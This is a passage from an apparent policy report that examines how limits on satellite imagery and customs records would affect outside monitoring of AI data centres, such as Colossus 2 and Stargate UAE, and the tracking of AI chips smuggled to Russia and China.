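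Cargo theft is a more specific danger. The daily American data can show a thief which container holds laptops, its seal number, the port and the estimated day of arrival. Most of that information's value to a thief is gone once the importer has unpacked the container, so delaying publication by a few weeks would remove much of the risk and have little effect on most monitors. The 2022 proposal would have kept the data secret permanently and did not discuss a delay.

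Governments under sanctions have the strongest motive to close their trade records, though outsiders have the least reason to sympathize with them. From Russia's point of view, detailed import statistics would help its opponents find and block its remaining suppliers. Starostina points out that Russian businesses and analysts also lost this information, which left officials' internal estimates unchallenged.

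Closing customs records usually harms monitors' work more than holding back satellite images, because a shipment leaves fewer substitute records than a damaged building does. An image bought weeks after a strike can still show the crater, but nobody can observe a shipment after it has been completed.

Secret trade records are easier to copy, however. Carriers, brokers, banks and customs clerks all handle them, and a database covering a year of imports can fit on a small drive, which helps explain why shipment-level Russian records stayed on the market. Monitors may therefore be able to get trade data that a government has closed, but they then have to prove that the data are genuine. If Russia has stopped recording some categories of goods, there will be no new records of those goods to sell, and researchers will have to rely on what the exporting countries choose to publish.

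## What the same restrictions would do to monitoring AI data centres

An AI data centre is a building or campus filled with specialised chips that train and run AI models. Outsiders track these sites because computing capacity limits how large a model a company or country can train. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, compiles an open database of the largest sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, though the true share could be from 30% to 78%. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres with satellite images but sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

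An AI data centre takes a year or more to build and then stays where it is, so short delays in releasing images harm this kind of monitoring less than they harm war reporting. Limits on image detail, however, are more harmful here than in war reporting.

### What images show of a data centre

Epoch usually learns of a site from the news, a company or another database, and then looks for it in satellite images. In one case, it knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they had studied an Amazon site in Indiana.

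Cleared land is the first sign of construction, followed by the frames of the halls and then their roofs. Free Sentinel-2 images are good enough to date each stage. A finished hall looks much like a warehouse from above, so Epoch looks for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation. Substations in China are often indoors, but the cables coming out of the building are still visible.

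Heat can show whether a site has started running. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this, because satellites offer much less detail. A hall 300 metres long and 100 metres wide would cover only three of Landsat's thermal pixels.

### From cooling units to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a site can support. Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Epoch then applies two formulas:

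IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

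At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch used its model to estimate their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Few checks agree that closely. The product specifications suggest that real capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch had another estimate, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, but Epoch had tuned the model on the same data, so this was not an independent test. Epoch claims, more cautiously, that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest site it tracks, in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW, so the likely range is about 740 to 1,450 MW. The second-largest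 site, listed at 946 MW, could easily be larger than New Carlisle.

Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. Epoch's cooling-tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes it harder for others to catch such mistakes.

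### Colossus 2, from cleared land to 946 megawatts

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates each stage of its construction.

| Date | What Epoch saw | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but gas turbines not fully connected | 0 |
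| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | A large array of cooling fans almost complete | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | That array running, a second about half built | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, turbines for about 900 MW | 946 MW |

The power figures match a company filing more closely than they match the images. SpaceX gave the power of the AI servers in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, as about 210 MW for the first cluster, 220 MW for the second and more than 400 MW for the next expansion. Epoch's chip-based method multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment. Applying this to the running totals of 210, 430 and 830 MW gives 239, 490 and 946 MW. The images confirmed that enough cooling and generating equipment was in place by the dates in the table. They could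 have exposed a claim of twice the real capacity, but not one 10% too high.

Analysts can also use images to check an official count. In April 2026 civil rights and environmental groups sued over the gas turbines that power the site from across the Mississippi border. The groups believed there were 33 turbines, and the state regulator later confirmed 46. The data firm Cleanview then counted 59 in images from mid-May. More turbines may have arrived by then, or the regulator may have left out some types, but either way the public learned of turbines that the official figure did not include.

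### What coarser images would hide

The chillers at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, have 24 fans each. The table shows how many pixels would cover one chiller, assuming it measures 12 by 2.5 metres (30 square metres).

| GSD | Example | Pixels covering the unit | Pixels per fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 3 m | PlanetScope | 3 | 0.1 |
| 2 m | US limit for Israel until 2020 | 8 | 0.3 |
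| 0.5 m | SkySat | 120 | 5 |
| 0.4 m | US limit for Israel since 2020 | 188 | 8 |
| 0.3 m | Pléiades Neo | 333 | 14 |

At 10-metre resolution, a cooling unit fits within a single pixel, although a long row of units might appear as a grey strip beside the hall. At 3 metres, a monitor could measure the strip but could not reliably tell chillers from generators or shipping containers. At 0.5 metres, a monitor could easily count the units but would struggle to count their fans, so Epoch prefers images at 30 centimetres or finer.

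If the United States applied its old 2-metre resolution limit for images of Israel to data centres, monitors could still date when land was cleared and roofs were completed. They could no longer count the equipment they use to estimate a large building's power in megawatts. They could still estimate power from floor area, but less reliably, because two halls of the same size can hold very different amounts of equipment. Today's 0.4-metre limit, which already applies to US vendors' images of any data centre in Israel, does much less harm to monitoring.

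Epoch buys high-resolution images, mostly through the reseller SkyWatch, from vendors such as Vantor and Airbus, and uses Sentinel-2 for frequent coverage. Planet's images are not central to its method, so losing access to Vantor and Airbus would hurt it more than losing Planet's daily archive. In the Iran war, newsrooms were hurt more by losing Planet.

### What a delay would cost

The sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table applies both figures to the holds Planet imposed in 2026. The last row covers 9 March to 29 November, when Planet had only partly restored its images of the Middle East.

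| Length of hold | Share of a one-year build | Share of a 3.6-year build | Growth of the largest site meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 14 days | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 116 days (9 March to 3 July) | 32% | 9% | 46% |
| 265 days (9 March to 29 November) | 73% | 20% | 137% |

A two-week delay in getting each image would hardly affect a monitor working at Epoch's pace. Epoch's dated observations of Colossus 2 from September 2025 onwards are at least 41 days apart.

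A hold of several months is more serious. Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 nearly doubled in the 70 days between 6 April and 15 June 2026. If a 116-day hold on images of the site had begun on 6 April, outsiders relying on them would have learned of the increase only at the end of July. Images delayed that long might be acceptable for a historical database, but they would be a poor basis for enforcing an agreement that required a country to declare a site before it passed a certain size.

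Much of the missing information could be recovered later, even if no satellite had taken pictures during the hold. Cooling units and halls stay in place, so a single image from June would have shown all those that SpaceXAI had added since October. It would not have shown when each one arrived or whether any temporary turbines had come and gone. A monitor would also have been unable to see pipes and internal walls before the roof covered them.

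How the government restricts imagery therefore matters less for data centres than for bombed buildings, provided the restriction ends. A limited-operations directive that stopped collection would leave a gap in the dated images, but the next image would still show the finished site. A permanent refusal to sell sharp images of particular campuses is the more lasting danger. For a known campus, the government would probably have to request this refusal rather than order it, because Vantor is probably exempt from directives where Airbus sells similar images.

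A refusal could also be easy to overlook, because most readers of a database like Epoch's would not notice that one site's latest image was a year old. Epoch's page for Colossus 2 lists only five high-resolution images, so a government or developer that wanted to hide a site would need to block only a handful of orders.

### Gulf campuses inside Planet's restricted area

Epoch's latest image of one site in its database, Stargate UAE, is more than a year old. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, with a planned capacity of 1 GW and the first 200 MW due in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November 2026, relies on a single high-resolution image from 16 November 2025, which shows two partly built halls.

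Epoch predicts from that image that both halls will be running by 1 December 2026. It judged they were three to six months behind a similar building in nearby Ajman but going up faster. The Ajman building was more than a year late. Epoch lists the type of cooling at Stargate UAE as unknown, so it cannot check the planned 200 MW by counting equipment as it did in Memphis.

Planet's indefinite hold covered the Gulf states, according to TheWrap, so monitors lost routine access to its images of Abu Dhabi taken from 9 March onwards. They could request individual images under Planet's case-by-case policy, but a building site's progress was unlikely to count as urgent during a war.

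Other vendors' images also became harder to buy. In October 2026, Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* told customers that for six months there had been "no-go security zones" where it could not deliver sharp images. Most were in the Middle East, with some in Europe and North America. The notice names no vendors, but Apollo Mapping resells images from both Airbus and Vantor. It also delivered an Airbus image of the Abilene campus used in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so the zones affected a supplier that Epoch has used.

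These restrictions may be why Epoch has no newer picture of Stargate UAE, but the evidence does not establish this. Epoch gives no reason for the gap, and more than three months of it came before the war. Sentinel-2 kept photographing the Gulf, and its free images would have shown whether more halls were going up. Epoch may have spent its limited budget elsewhere. By contrast, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* used satellite images to report that workers were roofing the first building at a US site in Shackelford County, Texas.

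It is also unclear whether all the lost images are available again. Planet's July release appears to have covered only Iran. Apollo Mapping wrote in October that the no-go zones had recently shrunk a lot, and by late November Planet had restored part of its Middle East imagery, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Neither account mentions Abu Dhabi or any AI campus.

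Planet's images are probably recoverable. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet's satellites kept photographing the region while software hid the images from customers, and the July release supports this for Iran. Planet's archive may therefore hold a near-daily record of Stargate UAE's construction. Vantor may have no such record, because it restricted new orders in parts of the Middle East during the war.

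### Whether attacks on data centres justify secrecy

Gulf data centres became military targets during the war. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps threatened 18 US companies and then allegedly hit Amazon's cloud facilities in Bahrain, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE*. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) treats strikes on commercial data centres as established fact. It says military planners should include such sites in their threat assessments because US and allied forces increasingly depend on AI for their decisions.

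On 3 April the Guards released a video threatening to destroy Stargate UAE. It opened with a Google Maps satellite view of what looked like empty desert, captioned "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", according to TechSpot's *Iran threatens OpenAI-backed Stargate AI data center*. It then cut to what The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes as sharp night-vision footage of the site. Google may not have hidden anything, because a picture taken before clearing began in June 2025 would also show desert. Planet announced its indefinite hold the day after the video's release, but no public evidence connects the two. The OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded a few days later that the campus had not been attacked.

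The video weakens the case for hiding a campus's location, since Iran already knew it and a site of 19 square kilometres cannot move. Delaying the release of images would not help either, because the buildings would still be there when the images came out.

A better argument for withholding detail is that the equipment a monitor counts to estimate power is also what an attacker would want to hit. Destroying the chillers or the substation could shut down a hall without a direct hit on the chips, and a sharp image would show where this equipment is and whether a strike had damaged it. To remove that advantage, a government would have to keep sharp images off the market for as long as the threat lasted, which would also prevent monitors from estimating the site's power.

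How much the restrictions would protect a site depends on the attacker. Iran had other sources of images during the war, but an armed group with little money and no state sponsor would find substitutes harder to get. The security case for restricting sharp images is therefore reasonable for a Gulf campus during a war, but much weaker for a Texas campus in peacetime.

Two companies that run public directories of data centres have already hidden some locations. Data Center Map says on its *Stargate UAE* page that it has removed addresses and coordinates in some Middle Eastern countries because of the geopolitical situation. Paying subscribers can still see them, so the removal stops only attackers who won't pay or can't pass any checks the company makes. Baxtel's *OpenAI* page marks the location of the same campus as withheld. Neither company cites a government order.

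Governments have also begun to give data centres special status. Britain classed them as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside power and water, though this status does not make their locations secret. In the United States, the plan that the House Intelligence Committee requested in 2026 concerns satellite companies, not data centres. But if it lets officials decide which commercial images are too sensitive to publish, they could include images of AI campuses without a separate law. They could cite the attacks in the Gulf to justify doing so.

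### A host country that also licenses the vendors

The five largest data centres that Epoch expects to be completed are all in the United States, where most of the leading imagery vendors hold their licences. The biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. The ranking may favour American sites because their permits and company reports are easier to find. Epoch has tried to correct for this by accepting smaller sites abroad, but most of the sites it tracks are still in the United States.

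The US government regulates the vendors, buys their images and has a strong interest in the sites that monitors want to photograph. It might want to protect those sites from sabotage or keep rivals from learning how fast the sites are growing. It also benefits when the same vendors sell pictures of Chinese data centres. Vantor's wartime releases showed damage in Iran but not at American bases, which suggests that the public record of data centres could become similarly one-sided even without a government order.

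There is no public sign that the government has asked vendors to withhold images of domestic AI sites. Epoch's latest image of Colossus 2 dates from 23 June 2026, when the restrictions in the Middle East were at their height. Apollo Mapping reported no-go zones in parts of North America, but nothing links them to data centres.

If the government made such a request, American sites would be easier than Gulf sites to follow without US satellites. Airbus already supplies Epoch with images of the campuses in Abilene and Wisconsin. Epoch also uses aerial photographs, drone footage and the permits that local governments publish. An air quality permit often gives the number and size of the backup generators, although at the largest sites the generators increasingly fall well short of the full load. For Abilene, Epoch had six separate estimates of power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and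 settled on 147 MW.

A monitor in the Gulf has far fewer alternatives to satellite images. Permits there may not be public, and flying a drone over a campus would be dangerous in countries that detained people during the war over pictures of attacks. The host government and the US government may both prefer secrecy. The conflict of interest could therefore harm monitoring most at overseas campuses built with American chips, where satellite images are often the only independent evidence of progress.

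### What satellites cannot show

Even the sharpest satellite image does not show most of what an AI agreement would need to regulate. Cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use, but not how much it is using. Amazon's standard data centre design has no obvious fans outside, though one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch's cooling model does not currently cover this design, which Epoch expects to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

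Images also don't show which chips a data centre uses. When the owner has not disclosed them, Epoch assumes a likely type based on what the company was buying about three months before the building opened. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power of one chip and by 1.74, a factor for the rest of the equipment. At 1,000 watts per chip, 100 MW would support about 57,000 chips. If the site contained an older model, the same power would support much less computing. Trade records, where they exist, can help test such assumptions.

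How the chips are used is even harder to observe from outside. A campus would look the same from orbit whether it was training one large model, training several small ones or answering questions from the public. The tenant may also be unknown, since many companies keep their rental agreements secret. Monitors know that Anthropic uses Colossus 2 because companies disclosed it.

Research on AI agreements therefore gives satellites a limited role. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) includes remote sensing, energy monitoring and customs data among the methods a state can use without the other side's cooperation. It treats data centre inspections as a separate method that requires access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check what chips are computing. It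 proposes security features built into the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and sources of information inside the organisations, such as whistleblowers. Many of these tools do not exist yet or still need serious testing. A government could use its own satellites (its national technical means) to find large sites, but journalists and states without satellites would depend on what vendors were willing to sell.

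## What the same restrictions would do to tracking AI chip shipments

Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside a data centre, so monitors use trade records to trace where the chips came from. Most often, they want to know how many have reached China. The United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips there since October 2022. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

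Customs records have contributed very little to public estimates of how many chips were smuggled, but they have been much more useful for identifying the companies involved. If governments closed these records to the public, identifying those companies is the work that would suffer most.

### How an AI server appears in trade records

Most AI chips cross borders inside larger products. Nvidia sells its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers, often eight to a machine. The HS code depends on the form in which the chips travel.

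| Goods | Likely HS subheading | What else has the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Bare processor | 8542.31, processors and controllers | Chips for cars, phones and household appliances |
| Circuit board carrying a GPU | 8473.30, computer parts, or 8471.80, other computer units | Memory modules, graphics cards for games |
| Complete AI server | 8471.50, processing units | Ordinary office and web servers |

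Two exporters can list the same board under different codes, and the extra digits some countries use to separate large servers from small ones cannot be compared across borders.

An AI server is easy to spot in a declaration that gives both quantity and value, because it costs far more than an ordinary server. TechSpot gives an average of $260,000 for one model of AI server, while an ordinary server may cost $5,000. Monthly totals obscure this difference, because 10,000 ordinary servers are worth about as much as 192 AI servers. US ship manifests omit the value, so a monitor must rely on the description to include a model number.

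AI chips also tend to be shipped by air. An eight-GPU server weighs roughly 100 kilograms and is worth about $2,600 a kilogram, and a large cargo plane could carry more than a thousand such servers. The public US manifests cover only sea cargo, so they miss much of this trade.

Sales through hubs cause a different problem, because chips may be billed to one country and shipped to another. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. It argues that the region was unlikely to need so many chips and that a reasonable share was probably bound for China. But the 18% counts sales billed to Singapore. Nvidia told investors that goods shipped there made up less than 2% of its revenue that year. Import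 records from the countries where the servers arrived would be better evidence of where the chips went.

Some Chinese developers use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict such rentals (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Even detailed customs records would not reveal the rentals.

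### The servers exported from India to Russia

Bloomberg's *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2024) is the best-documented case of journalists tracking AI hardware through trade-data vendors' records. Data from two vendors, ImportGenius and NBD, showed that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August that year. The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* reports that the servers were worth $300 million and went to two Russian trading companies.

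The finding depended on the model name, because the HS code would only have shown that Shreya was exporting computers. Even the model name left some doubt about which chips were inside, since the XE9680 comes with either Nvidia's H100 or a competing AMD chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia*. Lin and colleagues also had specification data for some of the servers, and The Decoder identifies the chips as H100s. At eight chips per server, the total is 8,888, which is presumably the source of Grunewald and Fist's figure of nearly 9,000. The price makes it unlikely that the servers shipped without their chips.

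The records also showed that the trade was unusual for this exporter. Shreya had sold about $22 million of medicines to Russia between January 2022 and August 2024, and its server exports over five months were worth more than 13 times as much. *Russia finds way to buy sanctioned Nvidia AI chips* (Kryzhnyi, 2024) reports that the investigation also traced the technology mainly to Malaysia.

India had not joined the Western sanctions, though the US says its export rules also cover foreign companies that re-export American technology. Shreya did not respond to a non-profit's invitation to comment, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions*. Nvidia responded to earlier smuggling reports by saying it insists that its customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions",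 as quoted by Grunewald and Fist.

The shipment records could not show who used the servers after the two trading companies bought them. Euromaidan Press' *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024) states in its headline that the military used them, which export records alone cannot establish.

Bloomberg named Shreya despite India's 2022 ban on publishing customs details that identify a company, though the ban may not apply if the vendors' data came from Russia.

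### Estimates of the chips diverted to China

*Nikkei* used customs data to value the American chips that reached Russia from China in 2022 at more than $570 million, up from $51 million in 2021. Nobody has published comparable shipment records for AI chips entering China, so researchers have had to estimate smuggling from court cases, press reports and online advertisements.

CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would enter China that year. Grunewald and Fist (2025) put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

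Most of that estimate comes from multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips, and a search of three Chinese websites done for the estimate turned up 132 listings. The estimate uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. With 70 sellers, 17 chips a month comes to about 14,000 a year and 1,000 a month comes to 840,000, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the volume per seller.

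They also modelled a second route, in which one to ten cloud companies outside China each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. They estimated only a 20% chance that this route operated alongside the first in 2024. Later allegations of large-scale diversion through such companies suggest this estimate was too low.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as more than one H100. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

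Epoch started with a list of alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for 89% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Epoch then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

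The estimate depends heavily on the last step, which adjusts for undetected smuggling. Suppose half of the alleged total really reached China, which is 141,000. The true figure would then be about 176,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, and roughly 1.4 million if they detect 10%. Epoch chose a median detection rate of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but has no direct evidence for it. Its report gives the top of the range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote.

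Epoch made a separate estimate from the Chinese resale market. Its median was 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the estimate from alleged diversions. Epoch combined the two, giving the diversion estimate more weight.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Use of customs data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | None in the model |
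| ChinaTalk, as Epoch reports it | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | None of its own for 2024 |
| Epoch | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | An import total for one company |

The three estimates roughly agree, but they share inputs, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's resale model uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and volumes. If reporters misjudged the size of the Chinese market in 2024, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Epoch's list of diversions is the most independent part of the evidence because it draws on indictments.

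### The mirror data calculation

Mirror data offer a way to look for missing goods without waiting for an indictment. Most countries value exports as they leave and imports as they arrive, so the importer's figure includes freight and insurance. The calculation allows for that:

gap = exports A reports to B × (1 + freight and insurance rate) − imports B reports from A

A positive gap means that A recorded more goods leaving for B than B recorded arriving from A.

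For example, China reported exporting about $525 billion in goods to the United States in 2024, while the United States reported importing about $439 billion from China. American import statistics leave out freight and insurance, so the comparison needs no adjustment for them, and the gap is $86 billion, or 16% of the Chinese figure. Part of the gap probably comes from importers understating values to avoid tariffs, and part from small duty-free parcels that the American figures mostly left out. The entire $2.5 billion Supermicro case would equal 3% of the gap.

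A monitor looking for chips would run the calculation only on the trade codes for computers, which removes most of the noise from other goods. An unusual result could still have several innocent causes.

| Innocent cause | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Goods leave in December and arrive in January | Positive one year, negative the next |
| A hub reports a re-export, but the importer records the country of manufacture | Positive for the hub, negative for the manufacturing country |
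| The two customs services choose different HS codes | Positive under one code, negative under the other |
| Goods enter a free-trade zone that the importing country does not count | Positive |
| One country hides a figure to protect a company's confidentiality | Either |
| The freight and insurance rate is wrong | Either |

The second cause matters most for AI servers. If Singapore re-exports a server made in Taiwan to Malaysia, Malaysia may record it as an import from Taiwan, which makes a lawful sale look as if the server went missing between Singapore and Malaysia.

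The freight rate also matters. Statisticians often assume freight costs about 6% of a shipment's value, but air freight on something as expensive as an AI server may cost closer to 1%. On the $300 million of Indian server exports, that difference alone would create a false gap of $15 million, or 58 servers.

Real smuggling, however, may produce no gap. If a server arrives in Malaysia lawfully and someone then sends it to China, the figures for the route into Malaysia still match. On the leg to China, both customs services may have recorded the same false description. A Chinese buyer might also declare the server honestly because, according to Epoch, selling such chips is not illegal in China. China's imports would then exceed Malaysia's reported exports, making the gap negative.

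The same subtraction can work better for a single company, using units instead of dollars. Epoch quotes a press report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, and calculating it doesn't require guessing a freight rate.

It still doesn't show where those 50,000 went. Some could have been in storage or in transit, at sites that the count missed, or with a lawful buyer. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang told the Senate committee that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but that Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after it blocked some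 inspections of shipments. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies. The Justice Department is still investigating.

### What survives when one source closes

The Indian case and the estimates for China rely on such different evidence that closing the same records would affect them very differently.

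| Source closed | Servers from India to Russia | Chips reaching China |
|---|---|---|
| Importer's records | Exporter, model, quantity and declared buyer survive, but not the confirmation of arrival | Estimates barely change |
| Exporter's records | The finding survives only if shipment-level Russian records are on sale | Estimates barely change, but intermediaries are harder to name |
| Both | Only other countries' totals survive, such as Malaysia's computer exports to India | Estimates barely change |
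| Company registries | The shipments survive, but not the ownership of the two Russian buyers | One company under two names may count twice |

Losing both sets of customs records would have ended the Russian investigation. A monitor might still have noticed a jump in Malaysian computer exports to India, but the totals would not have shown that a drug company was involved, and the obvious, innocent explanation would have been that India was building its own data centres.

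The CNAS estimate for China would stay the same if every government in Asia closed its customs records, while Epoch's estimate would lose some support for one large entry. These totals depend far more on access to Chinese shopping websites and to people willing to talk to reporters about the trade. Grunewald and Fist add that researchers have no physical evidence from China comparable to the weapons recovered in Ukraine.

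The Supermicro indictment refers to an unnamed "Company-1", and Epoch had to decide whether this was Megaspeed. It concluded from reports about the two companies' suppliers that they were different. If that is wrong, Epoch's list may count some of the same chips twice, in the two entries that make up most of the total. Researchers ordinarily settle such questions with company registries and shipment records, but foreign researchers have had less access to Chinese registries since 2023.

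Satellite images can provide a partial check when trade records are closed. Under Epoch's usual assumptions, 136,000 GPUs need about 240 megawatts, so power estimates based on imagery could show whether a company has anywhere to run the chips it bought. Prosecutors made a similar argument about Company-1, which they said lacked the capacity to store or use its servers.

### Licences and sales ledgers

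Governments and manufacturers hold records that would answer many of these questions, but each set has gaps. An export licence names the buyer and the approved number of chips, but licence records are normally confidential. When Congress asked about applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the Commerce Department provided a confidential list, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee can demand licence records, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks.

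The public occasionally sees export licence records. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, Lau and colleagues report. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. None of the approved chips had shipped as of May. Counting the approvals as deliveries would have inflated an estimate of China's supply by more chips than Epoch thinks smugglers delivered in two years. The records also cover only legal trade, because smugglers do not apply for licences.

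Nvidia's sales records are more complete at the start of the supply chain but do not cover the final buyers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* explains that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud providers. Huang attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". Grunewald and Fist argue that US law gives companies little reason to check buyers that far down the chain, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations.

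Inspections help only while the chips stay in place. According to Epoch, one order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, but the chips still reached China.

Grunewald and Fist would require owners to send the Commerce Department a report with serial numbers whenever more than 100 controlled chips changed location or ownership abroad within three months. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes digital waybills and mandatory reports from freight companies. Either proposal would create far better shipment records than monitors have now, but the government would hold them.

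### Chip location checks and the bills before Congress

A location check relies on evidence from the chip itself. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, uses data from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay is evidence of location because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, whatever answered is at most 1,000 kilometres away, and no part of mainland China is that close. A cheat can only add to the delay, so a quick reply is strong evidence of where the chip is, provided that nobody can copy its digital identity. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because networks are often slow.

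On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, to install the software. The aim is to let Nvidia verify the chips' identity and location during audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia has announced no penalties for refusing. By Epoch's figures, the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the system covers around 1% or less of the total. Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company could stop smuggling alone.

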